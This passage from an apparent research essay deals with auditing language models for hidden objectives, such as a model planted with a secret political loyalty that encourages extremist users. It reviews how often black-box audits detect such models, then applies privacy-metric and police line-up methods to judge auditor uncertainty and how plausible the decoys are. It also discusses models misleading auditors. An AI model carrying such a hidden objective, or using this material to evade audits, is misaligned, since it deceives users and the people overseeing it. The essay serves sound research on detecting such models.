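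These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same outside the test, but ordinary conversations may contain more or fewer answers that look suspicious. They also describe the reliability of a single flag, whereas an auditor can read many answers from one model. With a prevalence of 5%, GPT-4.1 would flag about 14% of the model's answers, compared with 10% for an innocent model. An auditor could notice that difference after several hundred answers, but only if they knew how often GPT-4.1 flags a comparable innocent model.

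### Five levels of knowledge

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) made that comparison with innocent models, and let auditors question the target as well as read its answers. The targets were secretly loyal to one politician. They encouraged users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The main audits covered four such models, all built on the open model Qwen 2.5. One had 1.5 billion parameters, two had 7 billion and one had 32 billion.

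The researchers compared auditors with five levels of knowledge. At each level, they tried five "static" techniques, which use prompts written in advance. Three appear in AuditBench: writing the opening words of the model's reply, letting the model write the user's messages, and having it continue plain text. The other two are asking the model directly about its loyalty and writing the opening words of a supposedly private scratchpad.

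Each technique produced 30 responses per model and level. The table gives the range across the four models when the techniques are combined, and the best result for any single technique on any model.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detections, techniques combined | Best single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | A hidden objective can be a secret loyalty | 0% | 0% |
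| 3 | Level 2, plus when the loyalty shows itself | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus who benefits | 3–6% | 17% |
| 5 | All of the above | 5–17% | 33% |

The first three levels produced no detections in 1,800 responses. At level 4, the best result was five detections in 30 responses, which came from questioning one of the 7-billion-parameter models directly. Knowing the beneficiary was evidently more useful than knowing the circumstances, but most attempts still failed when the auditor knew both.

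Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. To count as an admission, a response had to identify the politician, the kind of user who activates the loyalty, and the encouragement of extreme action. An auditor at level 4 named the politician in the question, so the model had less left to reveal. The AI judge that scored the responses also counted too many as admissions. The researchers reviewed its 106 positive verdicts by hand and rejected 35. But leading questions alone did not produce detections. Untrained Qwen models of the same three sizes took the same tests, and after the review none had a detection at any level.

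The results were less clear when the auditor could hold a conversation. The researchers gave Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing agent, instructions suited to each level and ran it 20 times per model. Up to level 4, the loyal and untrained models got similar scores for concerning behaviour. At level 5, Petri played angry people who supported the politician and were ready to take extreme action. People who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model, 50% with the main 7-billion-parameter model and 40% with the largest.

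They also found loyal-looking behaviour in untrained models, which had no loyalty to reveal. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, showed it in 70% of conversations. This was more often than the trained model of the same size, although with 20 conversations each the difference may be chance. The researchers note in an earlier account of the project, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black Box Audits*, that less capable models often help users with harmful requests anyway. When every request concerns the same politician, that general compliance looks like loyalty to the politician.

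To find out whether a model serves one particular politician, an auditor can repeat the audit with other names. Lamerton and Roger did this at level 5 with the main 7-billion model, substituting four alternative beneficiaries. The static techniques produced detections in 18% of 50 responses for the true beneficiary and in 4–8% for each alternative. Three of the four scores from Petri's conversations also separated the true politician from the others. The evidence is only suggestive, because the 95% confidence interval for the true name, 10% to 31%, overlaps with those for the alternatives, which reach as high as 19%. An earlier version of the static test, with only ten responses per name, had shown no meaningful difference.

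This check also measures how often the audit supports a false hypothesis. An auditor who suspected the wrong politician would still have found apparent evidence in 4–8% of responses. If that auditor had tested only one name, the result would not have revealed the mistake.

### Why information changes the result

These findings may be explained by information narrowing the search. An auditor who knows the beneficiary no longer has to consider every other politician, company or country that a model might serve. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor without this knowledge could test every combination of a plausible beneficiary and a plausible activating condition, then compare the results. With 50 beneficiaries, ten conditions and 20 Petri conversations for each combination, the auditor would need 10,000 conversations.

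Knowing the beneficiary also lets the auditor ask better questions. The loyalty appears only when the user is an extremist who supports the right politician. In separate tests with extremist supporters of other politicians, the main trained models showed the behaviour in at most one conversation in 100. An auditor at level 3 can therefore play a convincing extremist and still get only refusals, because the extremist supports the wrong politician. An auditor who knows the right one can complete the trigger and see the behaviour. This probably explains a large part of the gain in conversational audits at level 5. It cannot explain the results of Srivastav and colleagues, whose judges read the same answers in every condition and could not ask questions.

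An auditor with a short list of candidates and fixed evidence may still be unable to tell the candidates apart. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) either instructed a model to secretly wish to harm the user while acting helpfully or gave it no special instructions. He removed any answer that looked harmful or unusual, then showed GPT-4.1 the remaining answers and the two possible sets of instructions. GPT-4.1 had a 0.48 probability of rating a batch of 30 answers from the secretly hostile model as more suspicious than an ordinary batch, where chance is 0.5.

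Amram then tried a base model, one trained only to continue text. He placed a description of each candidate before the answers and calculated which description made the answers more probable. This method scored 0.94. With six candidates, it picked the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers, while GPT-4.1 stayed at chance, about 17%. Both had the same candidates and evidence, so GPT-4.1 failed because it couldn't detect the signal in the answers. Shortening the list from six candidates to two didn't help GPT-4.1.

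Results with the base model also show that a more specific hypothesis can help even when the questions stay the same. One of Amram's tests was to distinguish number sequences written by a model told to love owls from sequences written by one told to love trains. The score was 0.91 when the description mentioned a love of owls, 0.85 when it mentioned birds and about 0.72 when it mentioned animals in general. When the test used ordinary text instead of numbers, the more specific descriptions made little difference.

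Telling the auditor what to look for can also make innocent behaviour look guilty. In Srivastav and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 flagged 34% of the innocent code when asked to look for security flaws, but only 12% when given no category. The hint was still useful, because it cut the share of insecure code that GPT-4.1 missed from 28% to 6%. Some of the flagged code labelled innocent may also have been insecure, since human reviewers agreed with the researchers' labels on only 35 of 40 code samples, the joint lowest rate for any category.

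Other experiments show the effect more directly. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models told to check questions for hints reported them in 68% of trials, although the questions contained none. The model under audit can respond to suggestion too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) found that ordinary models pressed to name a hidden goal often invent one, such as keeping users engaged, and that a judge looking for a similar goal may count this as a confession.

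A placebo can separate the effect of useful information from the effect of suggestion. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested an AI judge that marked errors in answers written from a source document. The judge received the correct document, no document, or, as a placebo, an irrelevant document of the same length. The placebo raised the share of errors caught from 61% to 76%, but it also raised false alarms on error-free answers by 69%, because the judge marked more text and sometimes hit a real error. With the correct document, the judge caught 92% of errors and raised fewer false alarms than with no document. If an audit counts only the hidden objectives found, a placebo can likewise appear to help.

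Comparing two models is easier if the auditor has the same information about both. *Distill to Detect* (2026) told its auditing agents to look for a preference, but not whether it concerned animals, soft drinks or something else. It used the same instructions and scoring before and after applying a method meant to make the preference more visible, so a difference between the two audits cannot come from a better hint. The success rates still apply only to auditors who know what kind of objective to expect.

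### Information and set size

Neither of the two main studies measures the effect of set size alone. When Srivastav and colleagues moved from one category to ten, they also changed what the judge had to decide. The judge looking for needless refusals decided whether the answer addressed the question, and the judge looking for political manipulation decided whether the answer was neutral. With ten definitions, the judge decided whether any hidden intention was present. The condition with no category still included a list of warning signs, so it does not represent an auditor with no hypotheses.

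The judges also answered only yes or no and never had to choose among the candidates. Random guessing would be right half the time, whether the prompt contained one definition or ten. A judge that mistook a hidden advertisement for political propaganda and flagged it would still have been marked correct. No judge received a wrong category, so the results do not show how much of the benefit of receiving the right one came from suggestion.

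Lamerton and Roger did test wrong names, but their levels of knowledge differ in kind as well as amount. An auditor who learns who benefits can rule out the other beneficiaries, complete the trigger and supply part of the admission that counts as a detection. An auditor who learns the activating condition can rule out a different set of possibilities, and the two cannot be compared on a common scale. To isolate the effect of set size, researchers would have to give the same auditor the same transcripts with lists of different lengths, such as two, five and ten objectives. Every list would have to include the true objective, and researchers would have to draw the decoys at random from a single pool so that their plausibility did not depend on the length of the list.

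## Set size, entropy and the best guess

Two auditors can work from the same list of eight objectives and finish knowing very different amounts. One may find all eight equally likely, while the other is almost sure of one but unwilling to exclude the rest. Privacy researchers have several measures of an attacker's remaining uncertainty, and these give different results for the shopping assistant. Its auditor finished with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 for four objectives and 1/64 for each of the other four. Depending on the measure, that uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among eight, four or two equally likely candidates.

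The measures were developed for communication networks, and using them in an audit requires auditors to state their probabilities.

### Five measures of the same posterior

The simplest measure is the set size, the number of candidates that the auditor has not ruled out. For the shopping assistant it is 8, because every objective still has a nonzero probability.

Shannon entropy takes the probabilities into account. If the auditor gave a candidate probability p, then learning that it is the true one carries −log2 p bits of surprise. That is 1 bit for A, favouring vendor V, and 6 bits for E, flattery. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by probability:

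H = −Σ p log2 p = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/16 × 4 + 4 × 1/64 × 6 = 2 bits.

In *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, Serjantov and Danezis proposed entropy as a measure of anonymity. They interpret it as the number of additional bits of information an attacker needs to identify the user, and they call it the "effective size" of the set. Because a size in bits is hard to picture, other researchers convert the entropy H into a number of candidates, 2^H, as Wagner and Eckhoff (2018) describe in *Technical Privacy Metrics*. For the shopping assistant, this number is 4, since four equally likely candidates also have an entropy of 2 bits.

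Two bits also means that an auditor who chooses yes-or-no questions well needs two on average to identify the objective. The auditor could ask whether it is A, then B, then C, then D, stopping at the first yes. If every answer is no, two more questions are enough to find it among the last four. This method takes one question half the time and six at most.

Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, divide the entropy by the highest value it could have with N candidates. Their degree of anonymity is

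d = H / log2 N,

which is 2/3 for the shopping assistant. It is 0 when the auditor is certain and 1 when all N candidates are equally likely.

Min-entropy depends only on the most probable candidate. It is −log2 of that candidate's probability, which here gives 1 bit, or an effective set size of 2, so the auditor's best guess is as likely to be right as a guess between two equally likely candidates.

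The last measure is the expected number of guesses. Suppose the auditor checks the candidates one at a time, starting with the most likely, and every check gives the correct answer. The average number of checks needed to reach the true objective is

1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/16 + (5 + 6 + 7 + 8) × 1/64 ≈ 2.03.

With eight equally likely candidates it would be 4.5.

| Measure | Value | Equally likely candidates with the same value | Useful for |
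|---|---|---|---|
| Set size | 8 | 8 | A search that must not miss anything |
| Shannon entropy | 2 bits | 4 | A search that can test groups of candidates |
| Degree of anonymity | 0.67 | None, since they always score 1 | A comparison with the most anonymity the list allows |
| Min-entropy | 1 bit | 2 | A single accusation |
| Expected guesses | 2.03 | About 3 | A ranked list to investigate in order |

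### Why the sizes differ

The sizes 8, 4 and 2 differ because they give different weight to unlikely candidates. All three come from one formula, the Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable parameter α:

H_α = log2(Σ p^α) / (1 − α).

When α is 0, every candidate with a positive probability contributes 1 to the sum, so the formula gives the logarithm of the set size. As α approaches 1, the result approaches Shannon entropy. As α grows without limit, the largest probability dominates the sum and the result approaches min-entropy.

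*On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (Rebollo-Monedero, Parra-Arnau and colleagues, 2011) describes min-entropy, Shannon entropy and the logarithm of the set size as worst-case, average-case and best-case measures of privacy. Min-entropy is never larger than Shannon entropy, which is never larger than the logarithm of the set size. In this example they are 1, 2 and 3 bits. All three are equal only when all the candidates are equally likely.

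Which measure matters depends on how the audit result will be used. If the developer has to name one objective in public, it should name A and expect to be wrong half the time. How the other half of the probability is divided among the decoys doesn't affect that choice, so min-entropy is enough.

If the developer can investigate several suspects, the order and the probabilities further down the list matter too. The top three candidates include the true objective with 87.5% probability and the top four with 93.75%, so a developer that wanted to be 90% sure would have to investigate four. Rebollo-Monedero and colleagues call such a shortlist a confidence set, and compare using it to investigating a manageable list of suspects.

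A developer that has to find the objective, however much work it takes, may need to consider all eight candidates. Entropy is informative about such a search if one test can exclude several candidates at once. For example, testing whether the assistant behaves differently when the user isn't shopping might separate A, B and C from the rest.

### What set size and the degree of anonymity leave out

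Set size gives a candidate with a probability of one in a million the same weight as the most likely one. Serjantov and Danezis illustrate the problem with the pool mix, a relay that hides who sent which email. Suppose the relay holds 10 messages. When 90 new ones arrive, it forwards 90 of the 100 at random and keeps the other 10. A message can stay in the relay for any number of rounds, so each outgoing message could have come from anyone who has ever used it. After 100 rounds with new senders each time, the set has about 9,000 members, but there is a 99% chance that the sender was one of the 180 people in the last two rounds. The entropy is 7.0 bits, which gives an effective set size of about 129.

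Auditors face a similar problem because a conversation rarely rules out an objective completely. The shopping assistant's auditor could become 99% sure that the objective is A and still have a set size of 8.

The degree of anonymity uses the probabilities, but dividing by log2 N hides the size of the set. The degree is 1 whether an auditor has narrowed the search to two equally likely objectives or to 1,000. Díaz and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the lowest adequate degree and give two examples that roughly reach it. In one, the attacker gives two users probabilities of 75% and 25%. In the other, three of ten users have 25% each and the other seven have 3.6% each. The attacker's best guess is right three times as often in the first example as in the second.

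Grégoire and Hamel (2018), in *A Combinatorial Enumeration Approach For Measuring Anonymity*, likewise object that normalising makes the number of users seem irrelevant. Díaz (2005), in *Anonymity Metrics Revisited*, recommends combining the degree with the entropy, and applies both to Crowds, a system for anonymous web browsing. Members of a crowd pass a request to one another at random until one of them sends it to the website. Suppose one member is a spy, and members pass a request on with a probability of 3/4. When the crowd grows from 20 to 100 members, the spy's entropy about who made a request rises from 3.7 to 5.7 bits, while the degree falls from 0.88 to 0.86. The degree falls because the spy learns more in the larger crowd, 0.9 bits compared with 0.5, but the entropy still rises because the spy starts with many more suspects.

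### The long tail

Entropy can be misleading when there are many unlikely candidates. Suppose the auditor gives the true objective a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half equally among N decoys. The entropy is then

H = 1 + ½ log2 N.

Quadrupling the number of decoys adds one bit of entropy and doubles the effective set size, but the auditor's best guess is still right half the time.

| Decoys | Best guess correct | Entropy (bits) | Effective set size | Degree of anonymity | Expected guesses |
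|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 4.3 | 20 | 0.65 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 7.6 | 200 | 0.58 | 2,501 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 11.0 | 2,000 | 0.55 | 250,001 |

The case with 100 decoys comes from *Measuring Anonymity Revisited*, by Tóth, Hornák and Vajda, which compares it with a case of 20 equally likely users. Both have an entropy of 4.32 bits, but an attacker would pick the right user 50% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Normalising the entropy doesn't solve the problem. If the true sender has probability z, the degree of anonymity approaches 1 − z as the number of decoys grows but never falls below it, so in the table it stays above 0.5.

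Entropy can be fairly high even when the auditor is nearly certain of the objective. An auditor who is 90% sure of one objective and divides the other 10% evenly among a million decoys has an entropy of 2.5 bits. The shopping assistant's auditor had a lower entropy despite being only 50% sure. A network with a few hundred users is unlikely to have such a long tail of improbable candidates, but an auditor can easily create one by replacing "some other political loyalty" with the names of 10,000 parties and politicians.

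Tóth and colleagues also construct two cases with the same set size (101 users), entropy and degree of anonymity. In the first, the true sender has a probability of 50% and the others have 0.5% each. In the second, ten users have 8.7% each and the remaining 91 have about 0.15% each. The best guess is right 50% of the time in the first case and 8.7% in the second. But the expected number of guesses is 26 in the first case and 12 in the second, because an attacker whose first guess fails in the first case still has 100 equally likely users to search.

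They solve this by limiting the highest probability an attacker can assign to any sender. They argue that users care about their own messages, not the attacker's average uncertainty, and that an attacker who can guess a sender with good probability has already succeeded. They prove that if no probability exceeds Θ, the entropy is at least −log2 Θ. A limit of 5% therefore guarantees at least 4.32 bits of entropy, but that much entropy doesn't guarantee that the best guess has a low probability.

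Díaz objects to measuring anonymity by one user's probability because this ignores everyone else's. If two users have a probability of 1/2 each, the attacker cannot tell them apart. If one of 1,000 users has a probability of 1/2 and the others have less than 0.001 each, that user stands out, but min-entropy is 1 bit in both cases. This is a fair criticism of min-entropy but a weak defence of entropy, which rises from 1 bit in the first case to 6 in the second, implying that the user who stands out is more anonymous. The degree of anonymity falls from 1 to 0.6, which fits Díaz's intuition better.

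Another remedy, included in Wagner and Eckhoff's survey, is to calculate entropy only over candidates above a minimum probability. The result then depends heavily on the minimum chosen. In the example with 100 decoys at 0.5% each, a minimum of 1% would remove every decoy and leave one suspect, even though the decoys together held half the probability.

### Uncertainty and effort

In *Why I'm not an Entropist*, Syverson (2009), one of the inventors of the technique behind Tor, rejects this family of measures, including set size and min-entropy, as a general standard for anonymity. He argues that they measure an attacker's uncertainty rather than the effort needed to reduce it. At the time, Tor had about a quarter of a million users, which gives an entropy of about 18 bits for who is visiting a website. But an attacker who can watch a user's traffic both entering and leaving the network can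 easily match the two by their timing, however many other people are online.

Lower entropy can come with better protection. A Tor user who chooses at random among 300 entry points leaves an attacker with roughly 8 bits of uncertainty about which one they use. A user who always uses a few entry points run by trustworthy, competent friends leaves less uncertainty but is probably safer.

Similarly, in the 2025 auditing game, the team without training data could not tell whether the model's quirks came from direct training or from a hidden objective. If the two were equally likely, this was only one bit of uncertainty, but it was much harder to resolve without the data than with it. The number of bits therefore does not predict how long an audit will take when auditors have different access, and it may not even when their access is the same.

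Syverson accepts that entropy works well when the set is known and the concern is uncertainty within it, as with voters in an election. The set is also known when researchers audit a test model with a published list of candidates, but not when they audit a new commercial model.

Halpin (2025), in *Unifying Privacy and AI*, defends entropy against Syverson. Halpin agrees that no measure captures everything, but argues that without a common one, people can claim success for any technique by using a separate measure for it. Halpin also suggests that Syverson's real disagreement is about which attackers are realistic, since Tor was not designed to withstand someone who can watch the whole network. Halpin has a commercial interest, as an employee of the company behind Nym, a network designed to withstand that kind of attacker. The argument for a common measure also applies to audits, because their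 answer formats vary so much, but it doesn't show that the measure should be entropy.

A better argument for entropy is that it measures the search that remains, though it does so accurately only if the auditor can ask about groups of candidates. With a million decoys, the auditor's best guess is right half the time, and min-entropy doesn't measure how much work follows if it is wrong. Tóth and colleagues, although critical of entropy, suggest that an attacker who lacks H bits of information can make up for them with 2^H steps of brute force. Here that would be 2,000 steps, but checking the candidates one by one takes about 250,000 on average. If the auditor can ask about groups, the first question checks the favourite and, if it is wrong, about 20 more can find the answer by repeatedly halving the list, for an average of 11 questions.

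Whether auditors can exclude many candidates at once depends on the objectives. A test for political bias might exclude thousands if it reliably detected all of them. A narrow loyalty that appears only when a particular politician is mentioned may require a separate test for each politician, and then the expected number of guesses is the more realistic measure.

### Averages over models

Averaging entropy across many audited models can hide the ones whose objectives are easy to identify. With eight candidates, the patchy auditor described earlier has an entropy of 0 bits for half of the models and 3 bits for the others. The average is 1.5 bits, or an effective set size of 2.8, although the effective set size for each model is either 1 or 8.

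Mavroudis and Elahi (2025), in *LLMix*, found that an attacker can become much more accurate while average entropy stays almost the same. They simulated a relay with 100 users and trained a neural network to decide which of two users was regularly writing to a particular recipient. The network was right 58% of the time when it saw 256 messages entering or leaving the relay, and 96% when it saw 4,096. Over the same range, the average entropy per message fell only from 5.86 to 5.82 bits, equivalent to a drop from 58 equally likely senders to 57. Entropy barely changed because it was calculated for each message separately, whereas the network could combine clues from many messages by the same sender.

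Even for a single model, entropy can rise when the auditor learns something. Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007), in *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?*, call it a common misconception that more information always lowers the entropy. Suppose an auditor assigns a 90% probability to an assistant favouring vendor V and 10% to flattery. The auditor then sees a reply that is nine times as probable under flattery. The two candidates are now equally likely, and the entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1. Averaged over everything the auditor might have seen, however, information cannot raise the entropy.

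### Confident and wrong

None of the five measures depends on which candidate is true. If the shopping assistant's real objective were to weaken the code it writes, the auditor's posterior would still have an entropy of 2 bits and a min-entropy of 1 bit. Rebollo-Monedero and colleagues calculate the probability that the best guess is wrong as one minus the highest probability, which is 50% here. The auditor should expect that error rate, but it matches the actual rate only if the auditor's probabilities are accurate.

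Wagner and Eckhoff point out that an attacker can be certain but wrong, so uncertainty and correctness need separate measures. This matters especially in audits because the model may mislead the auditor. Suppose the assistant convinces the auditor that its objective is flattery, and the auditor gives flattery 93% and each of the other seven candidates 1%. The entropy is 0.56 bits, an effective set size of 1.5, which makes the objective look almost completely exposed even though the auditor gives the true objective only 1%. A more successful deception would lower the entropy further.

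Researchers who know the true objective can measure the error by scoring the probability that the auditor gave it:

error score = −log2(probability of the true objective).

This is the surprise on learning the truth, so lower scores are better. The auditor who believes in flattery scores 6.6 bits, which is worse than the 3 bits that someone with no information would score by considering all eight candidates equally likely. In the original example, where A is true and has a probability of 1/2, the score is 1 bit. Exposure also depends on which candidate is true, but only through its rank, so it would be 3 bits whether the auditor was 50% or 99% sure of A.

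Over many audits, the average error score equals the average entropy if the auditor's probabilities are accurate, meaning that objectives given a probability of 1/4 turn out to be true a quarter of the time. The shopping assistant's auditor would score 1 bit half the time, 2 bits a quarter of the time and so on, for an average of 2 bits. If the scores averaged 4 bits while the average entropy stayed at 2, the auditor would be overconfident, perhaps because the models had misled it. Grégoire and Hamel note that it's hard to know how much confidence to place in an attacker's estimated probabilities, but researchers can check an auditor's probabilities when the models being audited are model organisms.

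The check needs a reasonable number of models because one bad score does not prove overconfidence. Even an accurate auditor will sometimes give the true objective a probability of 1/64 and score 6 bits. An auditor who gives the true objective a probability of zero gets an infinite score, and one such score makes the average infinite. Researchers can avoid this by requiring auditors to give every candidate a minimum probability, such as 0.1%, which limits the worst score to about 10 bits.

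## Whether the decoys are as plausible as the true objective

Suppose a researcher makes the shopping assistant's audit look harder by expanding the list from 8 candidates to 16, adding objectives such as answering in rhyme or restoring the Habsburg monarchy. No auditor would take the additions seriously, so they don't help hide the assistant's loyalty to vendor V. Implausible decoys can also make the true objective stand out. If the list contained only favouring V and seven such decoys, almost anyone could pick the true objective without sending the assistant a message.

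Researchers can check for both faults by giving only the list to several guessers. If they pick the true objective more often than chance, the list itself reveals it. No published audit for hidden objectives seems to report such a test, but psychologists have used one on police line-ups since the 1970s.

### Mock witnesses and functional size

A police line-up shows a witness one suspect among several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. If the witness described a bearded man and only the suspect has a beard, anyone who has read the description can pick him out. Psychologists test for this fault using mock witnesses, who did not see the crime. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions of the task. Mock witnesses either read a description of the culprit and choose the person who fits it best, or get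 no description and choose whoever stands out. In a fair line-up of six, they choose each person about a sixth of the time.

Wells, Leippe and Ostrom (1979), in *Guidelines for empirically assessing the fairness of a lineup*, introduced a way to turn the result into a number of people:

functional size = 1 / (share of mock witnesses who pick the suspect).

If a quarter of blind guessers pick A from the shopping assistant's list of eight candidates, the functional size is 4, meaning A is as easy to guess as it would be among four equally plausible candidates. The audit then looks less informative, because the auditor's final probability of 1/2 for A is four times the 1/8 from an even guess among eight, but only twice the blind guessers' 1/4.

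Functional size doesn't depend on how the other guesses are spread among the decoys. *Effective Size and Defendant Bias in Eyewitness Identification Lineups* (Malpass, 1981) therefore treats bias towards the suspect and the number of plausible people in the line-up as separate aspects of fairness. A common measure of the second is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, which is the Rényi measure from the previous section with α = 2. Suppose a quarter of the guessers pick A from eight candidates, so the functional size is 4. If the other guesses are spread evenly over the remaining seven candidates, the effective size is 7, and the only fault is that A stands out. If B, C and D get a quarter each instead, the effective size is 4, and the researcher should replace the four decoys that nobody picked.

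Adding fillers to a line-up increases its effective size by less than the number added. In an experiment reported in the *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database*, line-ups of 6, 9 and 12 people had average effective sizes of 4.0, 5.3 and 6.6, so adding six more people to a line-up of six added fewer than three plausible ones.

Functional size can also exceed the number of candidates. If only 2% of guessers pick A from a list of eight, the functional size is 50. The guessers find A less believable than the decoys, so an auditor who shares their opinions starts out biased against the true objective. Both kinds of bias are common in police line-ups. *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, which draws on five field studies, found that between 33% and 68% of the sampled line-ups were biased towards the suspect, depending on the jurisdiction. It also found that the suspect attracted less than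 a fair share of the choices in 20% of line-ups, and it warns that a good average can hide serious faults in individual line-ups. A set of audits could have the same problem if guessers find some true objectives obvious and others implausible.

A reliable estimate takes many guessers. If five out of 20 pick A, the 95% confidence interval for the functional size runs from about 2 to 9, and with 50 out of 200 it runs from about 3 to 5. The guessers also need to think independently. If each of them gives A a probability of 30% and every decoy 10%, they will all pick A and the functional size will come out as 1, even though each thinks there is a 70% chance that A is wrong. This could easily happen if the guessers are copies of one AI model, so it is safer to ask them for probabilities instead of picks.

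A biased list of candidates doesn't always bias the person choosing from it. Menne and colleagues tested line-ups in which software had blended the fillers' faces with others, so that only the suspect's photograph was unaltered. Mock witnesses, who hadn't seen the crime, noticed the difference and picked the suspect too often. People who had watched the crime showed the same bias when the researchers warned them that one photograph might stand out and discouraged them from rejecting the whole line-up. They didn't show it with ordinary instructions, perhaps because they were comparing the faces with a memory and ignored the quality of the photographs.

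An auditor absorbed in transcripts may likewise overlook clues in the list. To test this, researchers could give the auditor the same list with a model that has none of the objectives on it. If the auditor still names A, the auditor is probably relying on clues in the list.

### Passing the test without the model

Research on training data shows how much can go wrong when nobody tries blind guessing first. A membership-inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, for example to detect the use of copyrighted books. To test an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and similar texts that were not (non-members). The non-members act as decoys.

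Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets built for such tests. They wrote simple programs that used only the texts, without access to a model. These blind methods scored higher than the best published attack on all eight datasets.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
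| WikiMIA | Members caught at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
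| Project Gutenberg | Members caught at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 50%.

The members in WikiMIA come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members come from pages about events after 2022. A program that only checked whether a text mentioned a date in 2023 or later identified 52.3% of members, more than the best attack did. A classifier based on which words each text contained identified 94.7%.

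Other researchers had noticed the problem with dates and tried to remove it, with limited success. One dataset compared research papers posted to the online archive arXiv up to February 2023 with papers from March 2023. Das and colleagues guessed that any paper citing nothing from 2022 or later was a member, which caught 10.6% of members with no false positives. A stricter dataset compared papers from February with papers from March, but the vocabulary changed even in one month. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a label from a conference with a deadline that month.

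For the Project Gutenberg dataset, researchers chose only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had added the members and non-members to its website at different times, and in between it had changed the format of its prefaces, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". Clues like this let a blind method identify 55.1% of members. The method still identified 16.6% using only the text of the books.

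In three of the eight comparisons, the blind method won by less than one percentage point. Most of the blind methods also learned from labelled examples, which some of the published attacks do not use. But a blind method can discredit a test without winning. If it reaches an AUC of 80% without the model, an attack that scores 80% with the model may still work, but its score on this dataset is not evidence that the model revealed anything.

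### Why matching the averages was not enough

LAION-MI, a dataset of captioned images, was built with particular care to make members and non-members alike. The members had English captions and the non-members had captions in other languages, which were translated into English. Both groups went through the same image-quality filter. Finally, a program was trained to tell the two groups' captions apart, and the final dataset is a selection on which the program did badly.

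Das and colleagues then looked for individual characters that were more common among members. One appeared in 0.6% of members and almost no non-members. Another, a special kind of space, appeared in 0.3% of members and in no non-members, because the translation program could not produce it. Russian letters were also more common among members, since a mostly English caption may contain a few foreign letters but a machine translation rarely does. The blind method combined many such short strings and identified 8.9% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

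Such clues hardly affect an average. Suppose 9% of members contain an unmistakable clue and the other 91% are perfectly matched with the non-members. Someone who picks the member from a random pair will be right 9% + 91%/2 = 54.5% of the time, which looks close to chance even though they know the answer for certain in 9% of cases.

Blind guessers could score close to chance over 50 audits even if four or five of the lists give the answer away completely. This could happen if researchers describe the true objective after months of work on the model, then ask an AI to write the decoys in a minute. Even when the descriptions match in length and tone, the true one can still contain an unusual word. For the analogous problem of testing whether a model was trained on particular data, Das and colleagues recommend using models whose developers divided the data at random before training, so that members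 and non-members of the training set come from the same source.

### Decoys that go out of date

In the cryptocurrency Monero, each payment lists the coin it spends together with several decoy coins, so that only the sender knows which one is real. Möser, Soska and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain*, found two ways to identify the real coin.

One way to identify the real coin in a Monero spending record was elimination. In the currency's early years, 64% of these records had no decoys, so anyone could see which coin was spent. If that coin also appeared as a decoy in another record, an observer could rule it out there, and each record solved this way helped to solve others. Elimination revealed the real coin in 63% of the records that did have decoys. Audits could be vulnerable to the same reasoning. If an auditor knows that eight models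 each have a different objective from the same list, every objective the auditor identifies shortens the list for the remaining models.

The other clue was age, because people usually spend coins soon after receiving them. Many of the decoys Monero's software selected were much older, so the real coin tended to be the newest. This was true in 92% of the records that elimination had solved, but that figure is too high for records in general because old decoys also made elimination easier. Möser and colleagues used simulations to correct for this and estimated that guessing the newest coin would be right 80% of the time overall. Under the software rules of early 2017, with four decoys, the guess would be right 45% of the time instead of the ideal 20%, so the five coins gave about as much protection as two equally plausible ones.

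Möser and colleagues proposed choosing decoys whose ages follow the pattern of real spending. In simulations with four decoys, this raised the effective number of coins from about two to about four. They also found that the pattern had hardly changed over time, and Monero based its later decoys on their research. Spending habits changed afterwards, and in April 2025 Monero (2025) warned that someone who knew the current habits could guess the real coin once in 4.2 attempts, even though each list now contained 16 coins. The project was already planning to replace the decoy system.

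Counting the coins that remained possible would not have exposed this weakness, because the coins' ages rule none of them out but make one much more likely to be the real one. According to *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024), elimination still left an average of more than 14 of the 16 coins in October 2023.

A list of decoy objectives can become outdated in the same way. Auditors learn from published work which objectives researchers like to plant and which ones appear in models by accident. A decoy that seemed natural when someone wrote the list may look artificial two years later, so researchers should repeat the blind-guesser test before reusing the list.

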